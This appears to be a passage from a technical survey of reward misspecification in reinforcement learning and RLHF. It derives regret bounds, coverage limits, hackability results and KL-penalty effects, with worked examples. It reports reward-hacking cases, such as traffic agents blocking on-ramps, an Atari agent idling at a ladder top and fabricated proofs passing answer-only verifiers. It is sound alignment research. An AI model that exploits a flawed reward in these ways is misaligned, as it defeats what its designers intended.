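It also requires the bias to be at most proportional to the step size, which itself has to be of order ε². The biases that Mu and Klabjan study can meet this requirement. Longer trajectories reduce the bias from cutting episodes short, and more training steps reduce the bias from an inaccurate critic, provided that the critic can represent the true values exactly. Mu and Klabjan leave the case where the critic's error cannot be removed to future work, and a frozen reward model has this kind of error.

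Even without that restriction, the second-order test would not detect the failure in the example with A and B. When B has a probability of 99.9%, the gradient and the second derivative of V_G are both about 0.0001. With χ = 0.0125 and ε = 0.0001, the test allows a second derivative of up to 0.0011, so the policy passes even though its regret is almost the largest possible.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

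Since the gradient gives so little information about regret, it helps to ask directly which outputs gain probability during training. Shang and colleagues do this for a single prompt, a finite set of outputs and a linear softmax policy with a feature vector φ(y) for each output y. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, and training is exact gradient flow on V_P. The logit of y then changes at the rate

Σ π(z)(r_P(z) − V_P)⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩,

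summed over all outputs z. If the feature vectors are orthonormal (perpendicular and of length 1), only z = y contributes, and the policy behaves like a tabular one. An output's logit then rises only if its proxy reward exceeds the current average, and it rises slowly if the output is rare. From this formula, Shang and colleagues derive five kinds of reward error.

| Reward error | Typical effect |
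|---|---|
| A bad output gets a higher proxy reward than the best one | Harmful: the policy can end at the bad output |
| A bad output that is likelier than the best one gets a middling proxy reward | Harmful: training can stall at the bad output |
| An output other than the best gets a wrong proxy reward below the initial V_P | Benign: the output doesn't attract probability |
| An output that is very improbable at the start gets a wrong proxy reward | Benign for a limited time |
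| A middling output that is likelier than the best one gets a low proxy reward | Beneficial: training avoids stalling there |

Overrating output B is an error of the kind in the first row. The third row holds because V_P never falls under gradient flow, so an output that starts below average stays below average.

### Stalling at a middling output

Suppose the best output has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a middling one has 0.8 and 94%, and a bad one has −1 and 5%. The average reward is 0.712. The best output has a larger advantage than the middling one, 0.288 against 0.088, but the gradient multiplies each advantage by the output's probability. The best output's logit therefore rises at a rate of 0.003 and the middling output's at 0.083, so the best output loses probability. As the policy becomes nearly certain of the middling output, the gradient vanishes and training stalls.

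If the proxy reward for the middling output is now −1, the average proxy reward is −0.98. Only the best output scores above that average, so training moves probability directly to it.

The theorem of Shang and colleagues compares the times that these two rewards need to bring V_G within ε of its maximum, where ε is smaller than the gap between the best and middling rewards. It assumes orthonormal features and a policy that starts with at least 80% on the middling output. If π₀(y*) is the best output's initial probability, the times are

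- at least of order π₀(y*)^(−14/13) with the true reward,
- at most of order π₀(y*)^(−1) with the proxy that scores the middling output as bad.

The difference between the two times can be arbitrarily large if the best output is rare enough. But the exponents are close together, so the guaranteed ratio grows only as π₀(y*)^(−1/13). With rewards 1, 0.8 and −1 and a target of 0.9, the theorem's lower bound exceeds its upper bound only if π₀(y*) is below about 10⁻⁷⁸.

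The actual delay can be far longer than the bound. Suppose the best output starts with a probability of 0.1% and a single bad one with 5%. In an approximate solution of the gradient flow with the true reward, the best output's probability falls to about 0.0016% before it recovers, and V_G reaches 0.9 only after about 360,000 units of time. With the proxy that scores the middling output −1, V_G reaches 0.9 in fewer than 300 units. If the best output starts ten times less likely, the delay with the true reward becomes about a hundred times longer.

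Shang and colleagues simulated the same three reward levels, 1, 0.8 and −1, with exact gradients. When the middle output kept its reward of 0.8, the policy concentrated on it and stagnated. When they lowered its proxy reward to −1, the best output gained probability from the start. The gap between the two runs widened as they made the best output rarer. Simulations with sampled gradients showed similar trends.

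In the example with 1%, 94% and 5%, the initial reward variance is 0.15 under the true reward and only 0.04 under the proxy, so low initial variance does not explain the stall. The variance under the true reward collapses later, when the policy has settled on the middling output. Choosing the reward with the higher variance before training would therefore mean choosing the slower one.

### Outputs that share features

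If the best and middling outputs have feature vectors with a negative inner product, raising the logit of one lowers that of the other, and Shang and colleagues prove that the stall lasts longer. For some initial policies, they also prove that V_G stays below the middling reward forever, adapting a result from *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation*. In that example, the training reward is the true one, and some parameter settings bring the probability of the best output arbitrarily close to 1, but gradient flow never reaches them. So when outputs share parameters, training on the true reward does not guarantee a good policy in the limit.

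If the inner product is positive, progress on the middling output can carry over to the best one. When the two outputs are very similar, scoring the middling one as bad can permanently keep the policy away from the best one, so an error that was beneficial becomes harmful. For example, a low score for half-finished proofs might speed up training if they crowd out complete proofs, but hurt it if learning to write them is a step towards writing complete ones.

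In a simulation where the best output started at 5% probability and the middling one at 50%, features with a negative inner product stalled the policy longer than orthogonal features did. With a positive inner product, the policy reached the best output without stalling.

### Errors on improbable outputs

The claim that errors on improbable outputs are benign rests on Proposition 2 of Shang and colleagues, given earlier. Under that proposition, the policies trained on the proxy and on the true reward stay within a distance ε of each other up to time T if the initial probability of the affected outputs does not exceed a limit. This limit shrinks in proportion to exp(−10B²T), where B is the largest feature length.

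The exponent has two parts. The first comes from growth in the probability of the affected outputs. Each logit can change at a rate of at most 2B², so that probability can grow by a factor of at most exp(4B²T). While that probability is small, the reward error changes the gradient only slightly. The second part arises because the two runs can diverge, which can amplify an early difference by another factor of about exp(6B²T).

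Solving for the time gives

T ≤ log(2ε / (Dπ₀)) / (10B²),

where π₀ is the initial probability of the affected outputs and D the largest reward error on them. The guaranteed time therefore grows only with the logarithm of their rarity.

In the earlier example with outputs A and B, output B is overrated by 0.2. Suppose it starts with a probability of one in a million. If the two logits are θ/2 and −θ/2, the quantity B in the formula (not the output) is ½, and the proposition guarantees a distance below 0.01 for about 4.6 units of time. The overrated output actually stays below 1% for almost ten million units, reaches 50% at about ten million, and has all the probability in the limit.

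In this example, the error stays harmless for much longer than the proposition guarantees, but no finite-time guarantee of this kind can extend to the limit of infinite training time. Shang and colleagues' claim that such an error "negligibly affects the outcome of policy gradient" is true of a run that stops early enough.

Sampling usually hides such errors even further at first, because a run that draws a few million answers will probably never draw an answer whose probability is one in a trillion. Shared parameters can remove this protection. If a reward model overrates padding, the policy may learn to pad from mildly padded answers, which are common, and this learning can make extreme padding more likely before the policy has ever produced any.

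### Tests with language models

Shang and colleagues tested whether their categories help predict which reward model leads to the best policy. They trained four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. They trained each language model three times with each of 13 reward models, and again used ArmoRM as the true reward.

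The usual measure of a reward model is its ranking accuracy, the share of examples in which it scores the preferred answer above all the others. The harm-aware version ignores a ranking mistake if all the dispreferred answers score below the policy's average proxy reward, since those answers should not gain probability. Two other versions give more weight to examples with answers the policy is likely to write.

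The harm-aware version usually predicted the rise in true reward better than plain accuracy. But the rank correlations stayed below 0.4 for every version, and some were negative. Weighting by probability did not help consistently, so errors on improbable answers were probably not the main reason plain accuracy predicts so poorly. All versions were much worse predictors when computed on a public benchmark, RewardBench 2, instead of the training prompts. The theory improves the measure somewhat, but not enough to make it reliable for choosing a reward model.

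Shang and colleagues tested the prediction about stalling in a second set of experiments. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two formatting constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint the answer met, and the other gave one point only if the answer met both.

When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, half points could teach it only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When the model initially met the two constraints about equally often, both rewards tended to work. In some cases with very unequal starting rates, however, the model learned both constraints quickly with half points and failed with the all-or-nothing reward.

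Training with an all-or-nothing reward also works only if the policy sometimes produces fully correct answers to reinforce. Shang and colleagues cite other work in which the initial policy almost never did. In that work, starting with partial credit and switching to the strict reward later did better than using the strict reward throughout.

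## How far the best policy for a learned reward is from the intended one

Suppose training finds the policy with the highest expected proxy reward V_P, although in practice it can stall well short of that. This policy earns almost as much true reward as the best policy if the reward error is small on every output, but if the error is small only on average, the gap can be as large as the rewards allow.

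### When the error is small on every output

Let π* be the policy with the highest V_G and π̂ the policy with the highest V_P. Since V_G = V_P − E[Δ] for any policy, and V_P(π̂) ≥ V_P(π*),

regret = V_G(π*) − V_G(π̂) ≤ E_π̂[Δ] − E_π*[Δ],

where the subscripts say which policy writes the outputs. If the reward error never exceeds ε in size, each term contributes at most ε, so the regret is at most 2ε.

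The inequality also shows that overrating the outputs of π̂ does harm, as does underrating those of π*, but an error that raises the scores of both equally cancels out. A constant error therefore does no harm, just as it causes no gradient bias. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that such an error also can't make picking the highest-scoring of n answers systematically worse as n grows.

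In a task with many steps and discount factor γ, an error of at most ε per step changes a policy's value by at most ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1 − γ). The regret is therefore at most 2ε/(1 − γ). *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves the closely related standard result that the optimal value of each action changes by at most ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the regret is at most 2. If step rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discounted total can reach 100, so the regret is at most 2% of the range.

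The bound can't be improved. Suppose output A has a true reward of 1, output B has a true reward of 0.81, and ε = 0.1. If the proxy underrates A by 0.1 and overrates B by 0.1, their scores are 0.9 and 0.91. The best policy for the proxy always writes B, and its regret is 0.19. Lowering B's true reward towards 0.8 brings the regret as close to 2ε as we like. If a task repeats this choice at every step, its regret can be brought as close as we like to 2ε/(1 − γ).

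### A tiny error can change the whole policy

Now let B's true reward be 0.999. If the proxy overrates B by 0.002, the best policy switches from always writing A to always writing B. The two policies have no output in common, but the regret is only 0.001. So the value of the best policy depends continuously on the reward, but the policy can jump. Xu finds that these jumps come from ties and near-ties, which are common in reasoning tasks because many different arguments lead to the same answer.

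The jump causes little regret only if r_G includes everything the designers care about. Suppose a verifier checks only the final answer and gives 1 point both to a sound argument and to a fabricated one that happens to reach the right answer, while the designers value the fabricated one at 0.2. The two arguments then tie under the proxy, and a bonus of 0.001 for brevity can determine which one the policy writes. If the policy writes the fabricated one, the regret is 0.8. This doesn't contradict the 2ε bound, because the verifier already had an error of 0.8 without the bonus. Xu also notes that designers can use such tie-breakers on purpose, for instance by adding a small penalty for verbosity.

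### Training controls the average error

Developers fit a reward model by lowering its average loss on a sample of answers, so a large error on a rare answer barely affects the fit. For this reason, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reject definitions that assume a uniform error bound. They find that in many realistic cases the proxy differs from the true reward by arbitrarily large amounts in some situations.

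Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the reward model is exactly right except on one output. This output has a true reward of 0, but the model overvalues it by 10. If it makes up one in a million of the answers in the data, the mean squared error is

10² × 10⁻⁶ = 0.0001.

The typical error, the square root of this, is 0.01, so the reward model would look excellent. A test set of 10,000 answers would contain the bad output with a probability of about 1%. Yet the best policy for this proxy produces the bad output every time, and if a perfect answer exists, the regret is 1, the full range of the true reward. Overvaluing the bad output by just 1.01 would lead to the same policy, with a mean squared error of only about 10⁻⁶.

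The error need not be so rare. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three outputs:

| Output | Initial probability | True quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| z₂ | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| z₃ | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy reward and quality have a correlation of 0.88 over the initial policy's answers, but the worst output has the highest proxy reward. Fully optimizing the proxy therefore lowers expected quality from 0.74, its value before training, to 0.4.

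### Data coverage

To get from the average error to a bound on regret, we need to know how well the data cover the outputs that the policies write. Let π₀ be the distribution of answers in the data, and define the coverage coefficient of a policy π as

C(π) = E_π[π(y)/π₀(y)].

It equals 1 if π is the data distribution itself, and 1/q if π always writes a single output that has probability q in the data. So a high coefficient means poor coverage. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

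E_π[|Δ|] ≤ √(C(π) · MSE),

where MSE is the mean squared error on the data. Inserting this into the first inequality of this section gives

regret ≤ (√C(π̂) + √C(π*)) · √MSE.

In the one-in-a-million example, C(π̂) is a million and √MSE is 0.01. Together they contribute √C(π̂) × √MSE = 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 to the bound, which exactly equals the error that the policy found.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) study this gap between error and regret in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They prove that a sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed average error there are data distributions that allow high regret. With a single prompt, the reasoning for both parts is short. If every output has a probability of at least q in the data, no output can have a squared error above MSE/q, so the 2ε bound gives

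regret ≤ 2√(MSE/q).

For a given data distribution, lowering the learned reward's average error far enough makes the gap between its best policy and the intended one as small as we like. But if we fix the average error first, there is always a data distribution containing an output so rare that a huge error on it hardly raises the average.

A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can give about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, so some answer has a probability of at most 10⁻⁴⁷⁰. No feasible amount of data can bring the average error low enough to rule out a large error on that answer. A useful guarantee therefore has to rely on the coverage of particular policies. C(π̂) is hard to control because π̂ depends on where the errors are.

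Could a cleverer method than plain maximization avoid the problem? Only in part. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, consider every algorithm that samples answers from an initial policy and looks up their scores under the reward model. Here C measures coverage by the initial policy. For any level C from 16 up to the largest possible, they construct a true reward, a reward model with the given error and a comparison policy with coverage coefficient at most C that beats the algorithm by at least

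¼√(C · MSE).

If the initial policy produces a good answer once in 10,000 samples and the mean squared error is 0.0001, the guaranteed loss in the worst case is 0.25. A method that gives less weight to high scores on rare answers can remove the dependence on C(π̂), but the dependence on how well the initial policy covers the good answers remains under any method.

More data can remove some errors completely, depending on how developers fit the reward model. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) assume that the true reward is the sum of a part that the reward model can represent and a part that depends only on the prompt. If developers fit the model to individual scores, the prompt-only part adds a term to the error bound that remains however much data they collect. That term disappears if they fit the model to differences between scores for the same prompt. Lee and colleagues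 then use coverage to turn the error bounds into regret bounds. The result requires scores that are right on average, so it doesn't help if annotators favor long answers.

Developers can also choose which answers to label. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) bounds the regret of KL-penalized training in terms of a reward error and a coverage factor. It notes that the coverage factor can be arbitrarily large even when the rewards are bounded, so its method picks answers to label that keep this factor small.

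### Rewarding the means instead of the end

The bad output in the one-in-a-million example was an arbitrary error. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that an ordinary feature of human judgment can also produce the worst possible policy. People often prefer a situation because of what it leads to. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may like the taste, or may dislike it and want to stay healthy. Standard reward learning doesn't separate these two reasons.

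The example has three states. In the common state, the reward is 0 and the action "move" succeeds only with a small probability p. When it succeeds, the agent reaches an instrumental goal with a reward of −1. Another "move" leads to the terminal goal, which has a large reward M, and the agent then returns to the common state. The agent can also choose to stay in the common state or at the instrumental goal. The designers want the highest average reward per step.

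Let M = 20 and p = 0.01. The best policy is to always move, which takes 102 steps on average to complete a full cycle and earns 19 per cycle, or about 0.19 per step. The worst policy is to move to the instrumental goal and stay there, which earns −1 per step.

Now suppose the proxy gives the instrumental goal a reward of 0.2 instead of −1. Staying there earns a proxy reward of 0.2 per step, while the full cycle earns 20.2/102 ≈ 0.198. The best policy for the proxy is therefore the worst one for the designers. The regret is 1.19, close to the error of 1.2. That error is small only relative to the terminal reward of 20, which the agent can collect at most about once every 102 steps.

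Such an error arises when a reward model confuses a state's reward with its value, the extra future reward expected from being there. In the example, the instrumental goal is worth 18.6 more than the common state, almost as much as the terminal goal at 19.8. If the proxy is a weighted average of reward and value, a weight of just over 6% on value is enough to make staying optimal. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed weight, however small, produces the worst policy once M is large enough and p small enough.

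They also prove that a common form of reward learning can put all the weight on value. Annotators compare two transitions from the same state, and their choices depend on each transition's reward plus the value of the state it reaches. The learning algorithm assumes that only the rewards matter. If the comparisons connect all the states, with unlimited data the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. In the three-state task, the resulting policy is again the worst one for every p below 1 and all but the smallest M. If annotators compare longer trajectories, the algorithm learns a mixture of reward and value instead.

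Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because it rewards only changes in value, whereas the learned reward here gives the agent the value itself at every visit.

According to Marklund and colleagues, a task is vulnerable when the agent cannot often visit states with high reward but can easily revisit other states that have high value and low reward. In earlier experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, an agent playing the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge had to climb a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward was already high at the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed there indefinitely.

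The theorem about small weights covers only the three-state task, and Marklund and colleagues expect that real learned rewards will rarely be exact mixtures of reward and value. The mechanism also needs a task with several steps where the agent can collect the same reward repeatedly. An agent that gets a score after each step of a long task has states to revisit, but a model that gets a single reward for a complete answer does not.

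### Proxies that cannot be hacked

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. A wrong proxy could still be safe to optimize if no such pair exists, because a policy change that raises V_P could then never lower V_G.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. If the proxy instead gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. This proxy ignores the kitchen but never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one.

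The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time. The first policy has the higher proxy reward (1 versus 0.9) but the lower true reward (1 versus 1.9).

Skalse and colleagues prove that the same happens in general. If the available policies include all small variations of some policy, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same value (assuming the true reward doesn't give them all the same value). For a single prompt, this follows because V_P and V_G are linear in the output probabilities. Unless r_P equals a·r_G + c for some a > 0, or one of the rewards is constant, some small shift of probability raises V_P and lowers V_G. A softmax policy gives every output a positive probability, so that shift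 is always possible. The result still holds if we consider only policies with nearly optimal proxy reward, or only nearly deterministic ones.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when there are finitely many policies, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither equivalent to it nor constant. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrects this theorem, which fails if the policies all lie on one line, for instance if they are A, B and an even mixture of the two. Any reward then ranks the policies in order along the line, in the opposite order, or all equally, so a non-constant proxy that disagrees with the true reward reverses the whole ranking.

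The 2026 paper also extends the theory to world models, which are learned predictions of how an environment responds to actions. Almost any error in such a model can reverse the ranking of some pair of policies. Many of these reversals are negligible, so the paper counts one only if the gap in value between the two policies exceeds a chosen tolerance under both models. If the predicted probabilities are off by at most δ in total variation distance and step rewards lie between 0 and 1, no reversal counts at a tolerance of δ/(1 − γ)² or more, which is 10,000δ for γ = 0.99.

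The same relaxation works for rewards. If the reward error is at most ε per step and the two rewards rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, the argument for the 2ε bound shows that the policies' returns differ by at most ε/(1 − γ) under at least one of the rewards. For γ = 0.99, this is 100ε. Errors in a world model can grow much faster with the length of the task than errors in a reward.

Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict". It considers every pair of policies, including pairs that no training run would visit, and they stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues propose a weaker standard. They require the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the behavior of a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning, and call it hackable if optimizing it yields less true reward than the base policy does. The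 three-output proxy, which has a correlation of 0.88, is also hackable by this standard.

For a policy π and a correlation ρ > 0, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

gain in V_G ≥ (1/ρ)(gain in V_P − √((1 − ρ²)(C(π) − 1))).

The gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. C(π) is the coverage coefficient with the base policy in place of the data. In the three-output example, C(π̂) is 50 and V_P rises by 1.25 standard deviations. Under the theorem, V_G could then fall by up to 2.4 standard deviations, and it actually falls by 2.2. A high correlation is therefore reassuring only for policies close to the base policy.

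### The geometry of over-optimization

The true reward often rises early in training and falls later. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain this geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The possible frequencies form a polytope, a shape with flat faces, and every reward is a linear function on it. We can then measure how different two rewards are by the angle between their directions of steepest increase within the polytope. An angle of zero means the two rewards rank all policies identically.

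For a single prompt with three outputs, the polytope is a triangle whose corners are the policies that always write the same output. Suppose the rewards of A, B and C are 0.6, 1 and 0 under the true reward and 1, 0.8 and 0 under the proxy. The angle between the two is 34°. Steepest ascent on the proxy from the center of the triangle goes through three points:

| Point on the path | Probabilities of A, B and C | V_P | V_G |
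|---|---|---|---|
| Center | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Edge of the triangle | 56%, 44%, 0% | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Corner | 100%, 0%, 0% | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Both rewards increase until the path hits the edge, because both are low for C. After that, the policy can improve V_P only by moving probability from B to A, which lowers V_G. In general, V_G rises along the first stretch whenever the angle is below 90°. The path has to turn each time it hits a new face, and the new direction may lower the true reward. Steepest ascent also gains less and less proxy reward per unit of distance, which makes a turn that does so more likely late in training.

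Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this. If the angle is at most φ, training should stop as soon as the proxy reward gained per unit of distance falls below sin φ times the gain in the proxy's steepest direction. Beyond that point, some true reward within angle φ of the proxy would decrease. In the example, the gain drops from 0.75 to 0.14 at the edge, below the threshold of 0.42. Stopping there gives a true reward of 0.78 instead of 0.60.

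The rule is pessimistic, since most of the rewards within that angle would keep rising if optimization continued. If the proxy in the example were exactly right, stopping at the edge would give up the last 0.09. In experiments, the rule prevented every decline but lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule also requires a bound on the angle. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that designers might estimate this bound for a learned reward from the learning algorithm and the amount of training data, or directly if they can evaluate the true reward, for example through expert judgment.

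The geometric account assumes that training roughly follows steepest ascent in the polytope. But softmax policy gradient multiplies each output's advantage by its probability, so it can follow a very different path to the same corner.

An imperfect proxy doesn't by itself determine how the true reward changes as optimization gets stronger. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for certain families of policies with a single setting for the strength of optimization, the true reward either changes in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that this turning point can also be a low, with the true reward falling first and rising later.

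### Worst cases and typical ones

The theorems describe the worst error compatible with their assumptions, and the errors real reward models make may be less damaging. The coverage bound is reached only if the error is concentrated on exactly the outputs the policy ends up writing.

But optimization searches for overvalued outputs. In the one-in-a-million example, nobody had to place the error where it would do the most damage, because the policy with the highest V_P writes the overvalued output wherever it is. A worst-case theorem doesn't establish how often a real reward model has an overvalued bad output that scores higher than every good one.

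Karwowski and colleagues estimated how often the true reward declines after an initial rise. They generated small random environments, such as grids, trees and cliffs, and pairs of random rewards. One reward in each pair was the true one, and the proxies were mixtures of the two. The true reward eventually declined in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. This figure doesn't carry over to language models, since it depends on how the experimenters drew the rewards and how many proxies were nearly correct. It also includes declines of any size and leaves out proxies under which V_G levels off far below the optimum.

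Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies in five environments where proxy and true reward were correlated under the base policy. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs with no penalty for moving away from the base policy.

| Environment | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
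| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was short commutes. The trained cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway sped up while the cars on the ramps stood still. For RLHF, a larger reward model served as the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues left out the last run because a policy could hack that model too.

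All five proxies failed, but this doesn't show how often proxies fail in general. Three of the environments were known examples of reward hacking from an earlier study by Pan and colleagues, and the tomato task was designed to illustrate it. In the earlier study, optimization led to hacking for five of the nine hand-built proxies.

Both the frequency and the harm of reward hacking may change as optimizers improve. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, agree that most known examples are benign and that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective. But they argue that this depends on the optimizers' limited capability. In their model, the reward depends only on outcomes, nearly all possible outcomes are close to worthless, and the present state of the world is much better. A random policy does little harm because it can't bring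 about anything unusual, but a policy that perfectly maximizes an uninformed reward brings about some extreme outcome, which is almost certainly bad.

Under the theorems' conditions, a sufficiently capable optimizer of nearly any fixed proxy leads to catastrophe unless the designers supply an impractically large amount of information about the true reward. The training data limits how much of that information the proxy can contain. Under the same conditions, limiting the optimizer's capability by the right amount provably gives better results than not optimizing at all. The theorems assume that training reaches the true maximum of V_P, so how well they apply to present systems depends on how close training comes to that maximum.

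## How a KL penalty changes the limit

Developers often stop a policy from reaching the maximum of V_P by charging it for moving away from a reference policy π₀, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The charge is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖π₀) = E_π[log(π(y)/π₀(y))],

which is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as π favors answers that π₀ rarely gives. Training then climbs V_P − β KL(π‖π₀). The best policy for this objective has a closed form, so we can work out exactly what a reward error does to it.

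### The optimum in closed form

For a single prompt, define the policy

π_P(y) = π₀(y) exp(r_P(y)/β) / Z_P, where Z_P = E_π₀[exp(r_P/β)].

Solving for the reward gives r_P = β log(π_P/π₀) + β log Z_P. If we insert this into the objective, we get, for any policy π,

V_P(π) − β KL(π‖π₀) = β log Z_P − β KL(π‖π_P).

Marklund and colleagues use this identity in one of their proofs. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical policies, so π_P is the unique optimum.

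Let π_G be the optimum for the true reward. Since r_P = r_G + Δ, the proxy's optimum is

π_P(y) ∝ π_G(y) exp(Δ(y)/β).

With a KL penalty of weight β, a reward error of Δ multiplies an answer's probability under the intended optimum by exp(Δ/β), before normalization. With β = 1, overrating an answer by 0.5 raises its probability relative to correctly scored answers by a factor of 1.6. With β = 0.1, the factor is 148. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* notes that this factor can dominate the selection when β is small.

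The optimum can change abruptly as β decreases. In the earlier one-in-a-million example, lowering β from 1 to 0.5 raises the overvalued output's probability at the optimum from at most 2.2% to at least 98%.

For a verifier that returns 0 or 1, *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) states that the log-odds of the pass rate rise by exactly 1/β at the optimum. A pass rate of 1% becomes 6.9% with β = 0.5 and 99.6% with β = 0.1. The probability of every passing answer rises by the same factor, so if a quarter of the passing answers are wrong under π₀, a quarter are still wrong at the optimum, whatever β is.

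### Regret under the penalty

The same identity holds for the true reward, with π_G in place of π_P. The policy π_P therefore scores exactly β KL(π_P‖π_G) below the best policy on the objective V_G − β KL(π‖π₀).

To bound this, follow the policies π_u ∝ π_G exp(uΔ) from u = 0, where π_u is π_G, to u = 1/β, where it is π_P. Let ψ(u) = log E[exp(uΔ)], with the average taken under π_G. Its first derivative is the mean of Δ under π_u, and its second derivative is the variance. Then

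KL(π_P‖π_G) = ψ′(1/β)/β − ψ(1/β) = ∫ uψ″(u) du,

where the integral runs from 0 to 1/β. If |Δ| ≤ ε, the variance is at most ε² and the integral at most ε²/(2β²). Multiplying by β gives

penalized regret = β KL(π_P‖π_G) ≤ ε²/(2β).

This bound has the same form as the floor b²/(2μ) for a quadratic loss, with β in place of the curvature μ. Halving the reward error cuts the bound to a quarter. Unlike the floor, the bound doesn't depend on how the policy's parameters produce its probabilities, but it assumes that training finds the optimum.

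Adding a constant to Δ changes nothing, so ε can be half the difference between the largest and smallest errors. The earlier outputs A and B have true rewards of 1 and 0.9, and the proxy overrates B by 0.2, so ε = 0.1. Suppose π₀ gives each output a probability of one half.

| β | Probability of A under π_G | Probability of A under π_P | Penalized regret | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 48% | 0.005 | 0.005 |
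| 0.1 | 73% | 27% | 0.046 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 0.005% | 0.1 | 0.5 |

A's logit went to minus infinity without a penalty, but with the KL penalty it converges to −0.1/β. The parameters therefore stay bounded, which is a condition of Tadić and Doucet's theorem.

A low penalized regret doesn't imply a low regret in V_G, because the penalty itself holds the policy back. A policy that always writes the best answer y* has a KL divergence of log(1/π₀(y*)) from the reference. Comparing π_P with that policy gives

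regret ≤ β log(1/π₀(y*)) + ε²/(2β).

With the best choice of β, the right-hand side is ε√(2 log(1/π₀(y*))). This is smaller than the 2ε bound for training without a penalty only if π₀(y*) exceeds about 13.5%. So if the reward error is small on every answer, worst-case theory gives little reason to use a penalty.

The argument for a penalty is stronger when the error is small only on average, because the regret bound then contains the coverage coefficient C(π̂) of the trained policy. If the proxy rewards span a range R, the penalty keeps every answer at most exp(R/β) times as likely as under π₀, so the coefficient is also at most exp(R/β). With R = 1 and a mean squared error of 0.0001 under π₀, the average absolute error under π_P is at most about 0.016 for β = 1. For β = 0.1 the bound is 1.5, which is useless because it exceeds the whole range of the proxy rewards. In *Theoretical Limits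 of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove a related bound on the gap in true reward between π_G and π_P. Their bound is proportional to the root-mean-square error under the reference policy, with a constant that depends on β.

### Where the true reward peaks

As β shrinks, the optimum moves away from π₀. Differentiating log π_P with respect to 1/β gives r_P − V_P, and therefore

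dV_G / d(1/β) = E[r_G(r_P − V_P)] = Cov(r_G, r_P),

where the covariance is under the current optimum, not under π₀. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) uses the same rule. V_P rises at a rate equal to the variance of r_P, so it never falls. V_G rises only while the two rewards have a positive covariance, and it peaks where the covariance reaches zero.

Suppose a good, a neutral and a bad output have starting probabilities 0.1, 0.899 and 0.001. Their true rewards are 1, 0 and −1, and their proxy rewards are 1, 0 and 2.

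| 1/β | Good | Neutral | Bad | KL from π₀ | V_P | V_G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 89.9% | 0.1% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 23% | 76% | 0.6% | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 44% | 53% | 3% | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2.85 | 59% | 31% | 10% | 1.19 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 58% | 10% | 32% | 2.66 | 1.22 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 39% | 2% | 58% | 4.17 | 1.56 | −0.19 |

The two rewards have a correlation of 0.95 under π₀ because the bad output is too rare to lower it much. But the ratio of bad to good outputs is 0.01·exp(1/β), so the bad output becomes more common than the good one once 1/β exceeds 4.6. V_P rises throughout, with no kink where V_G peaks.

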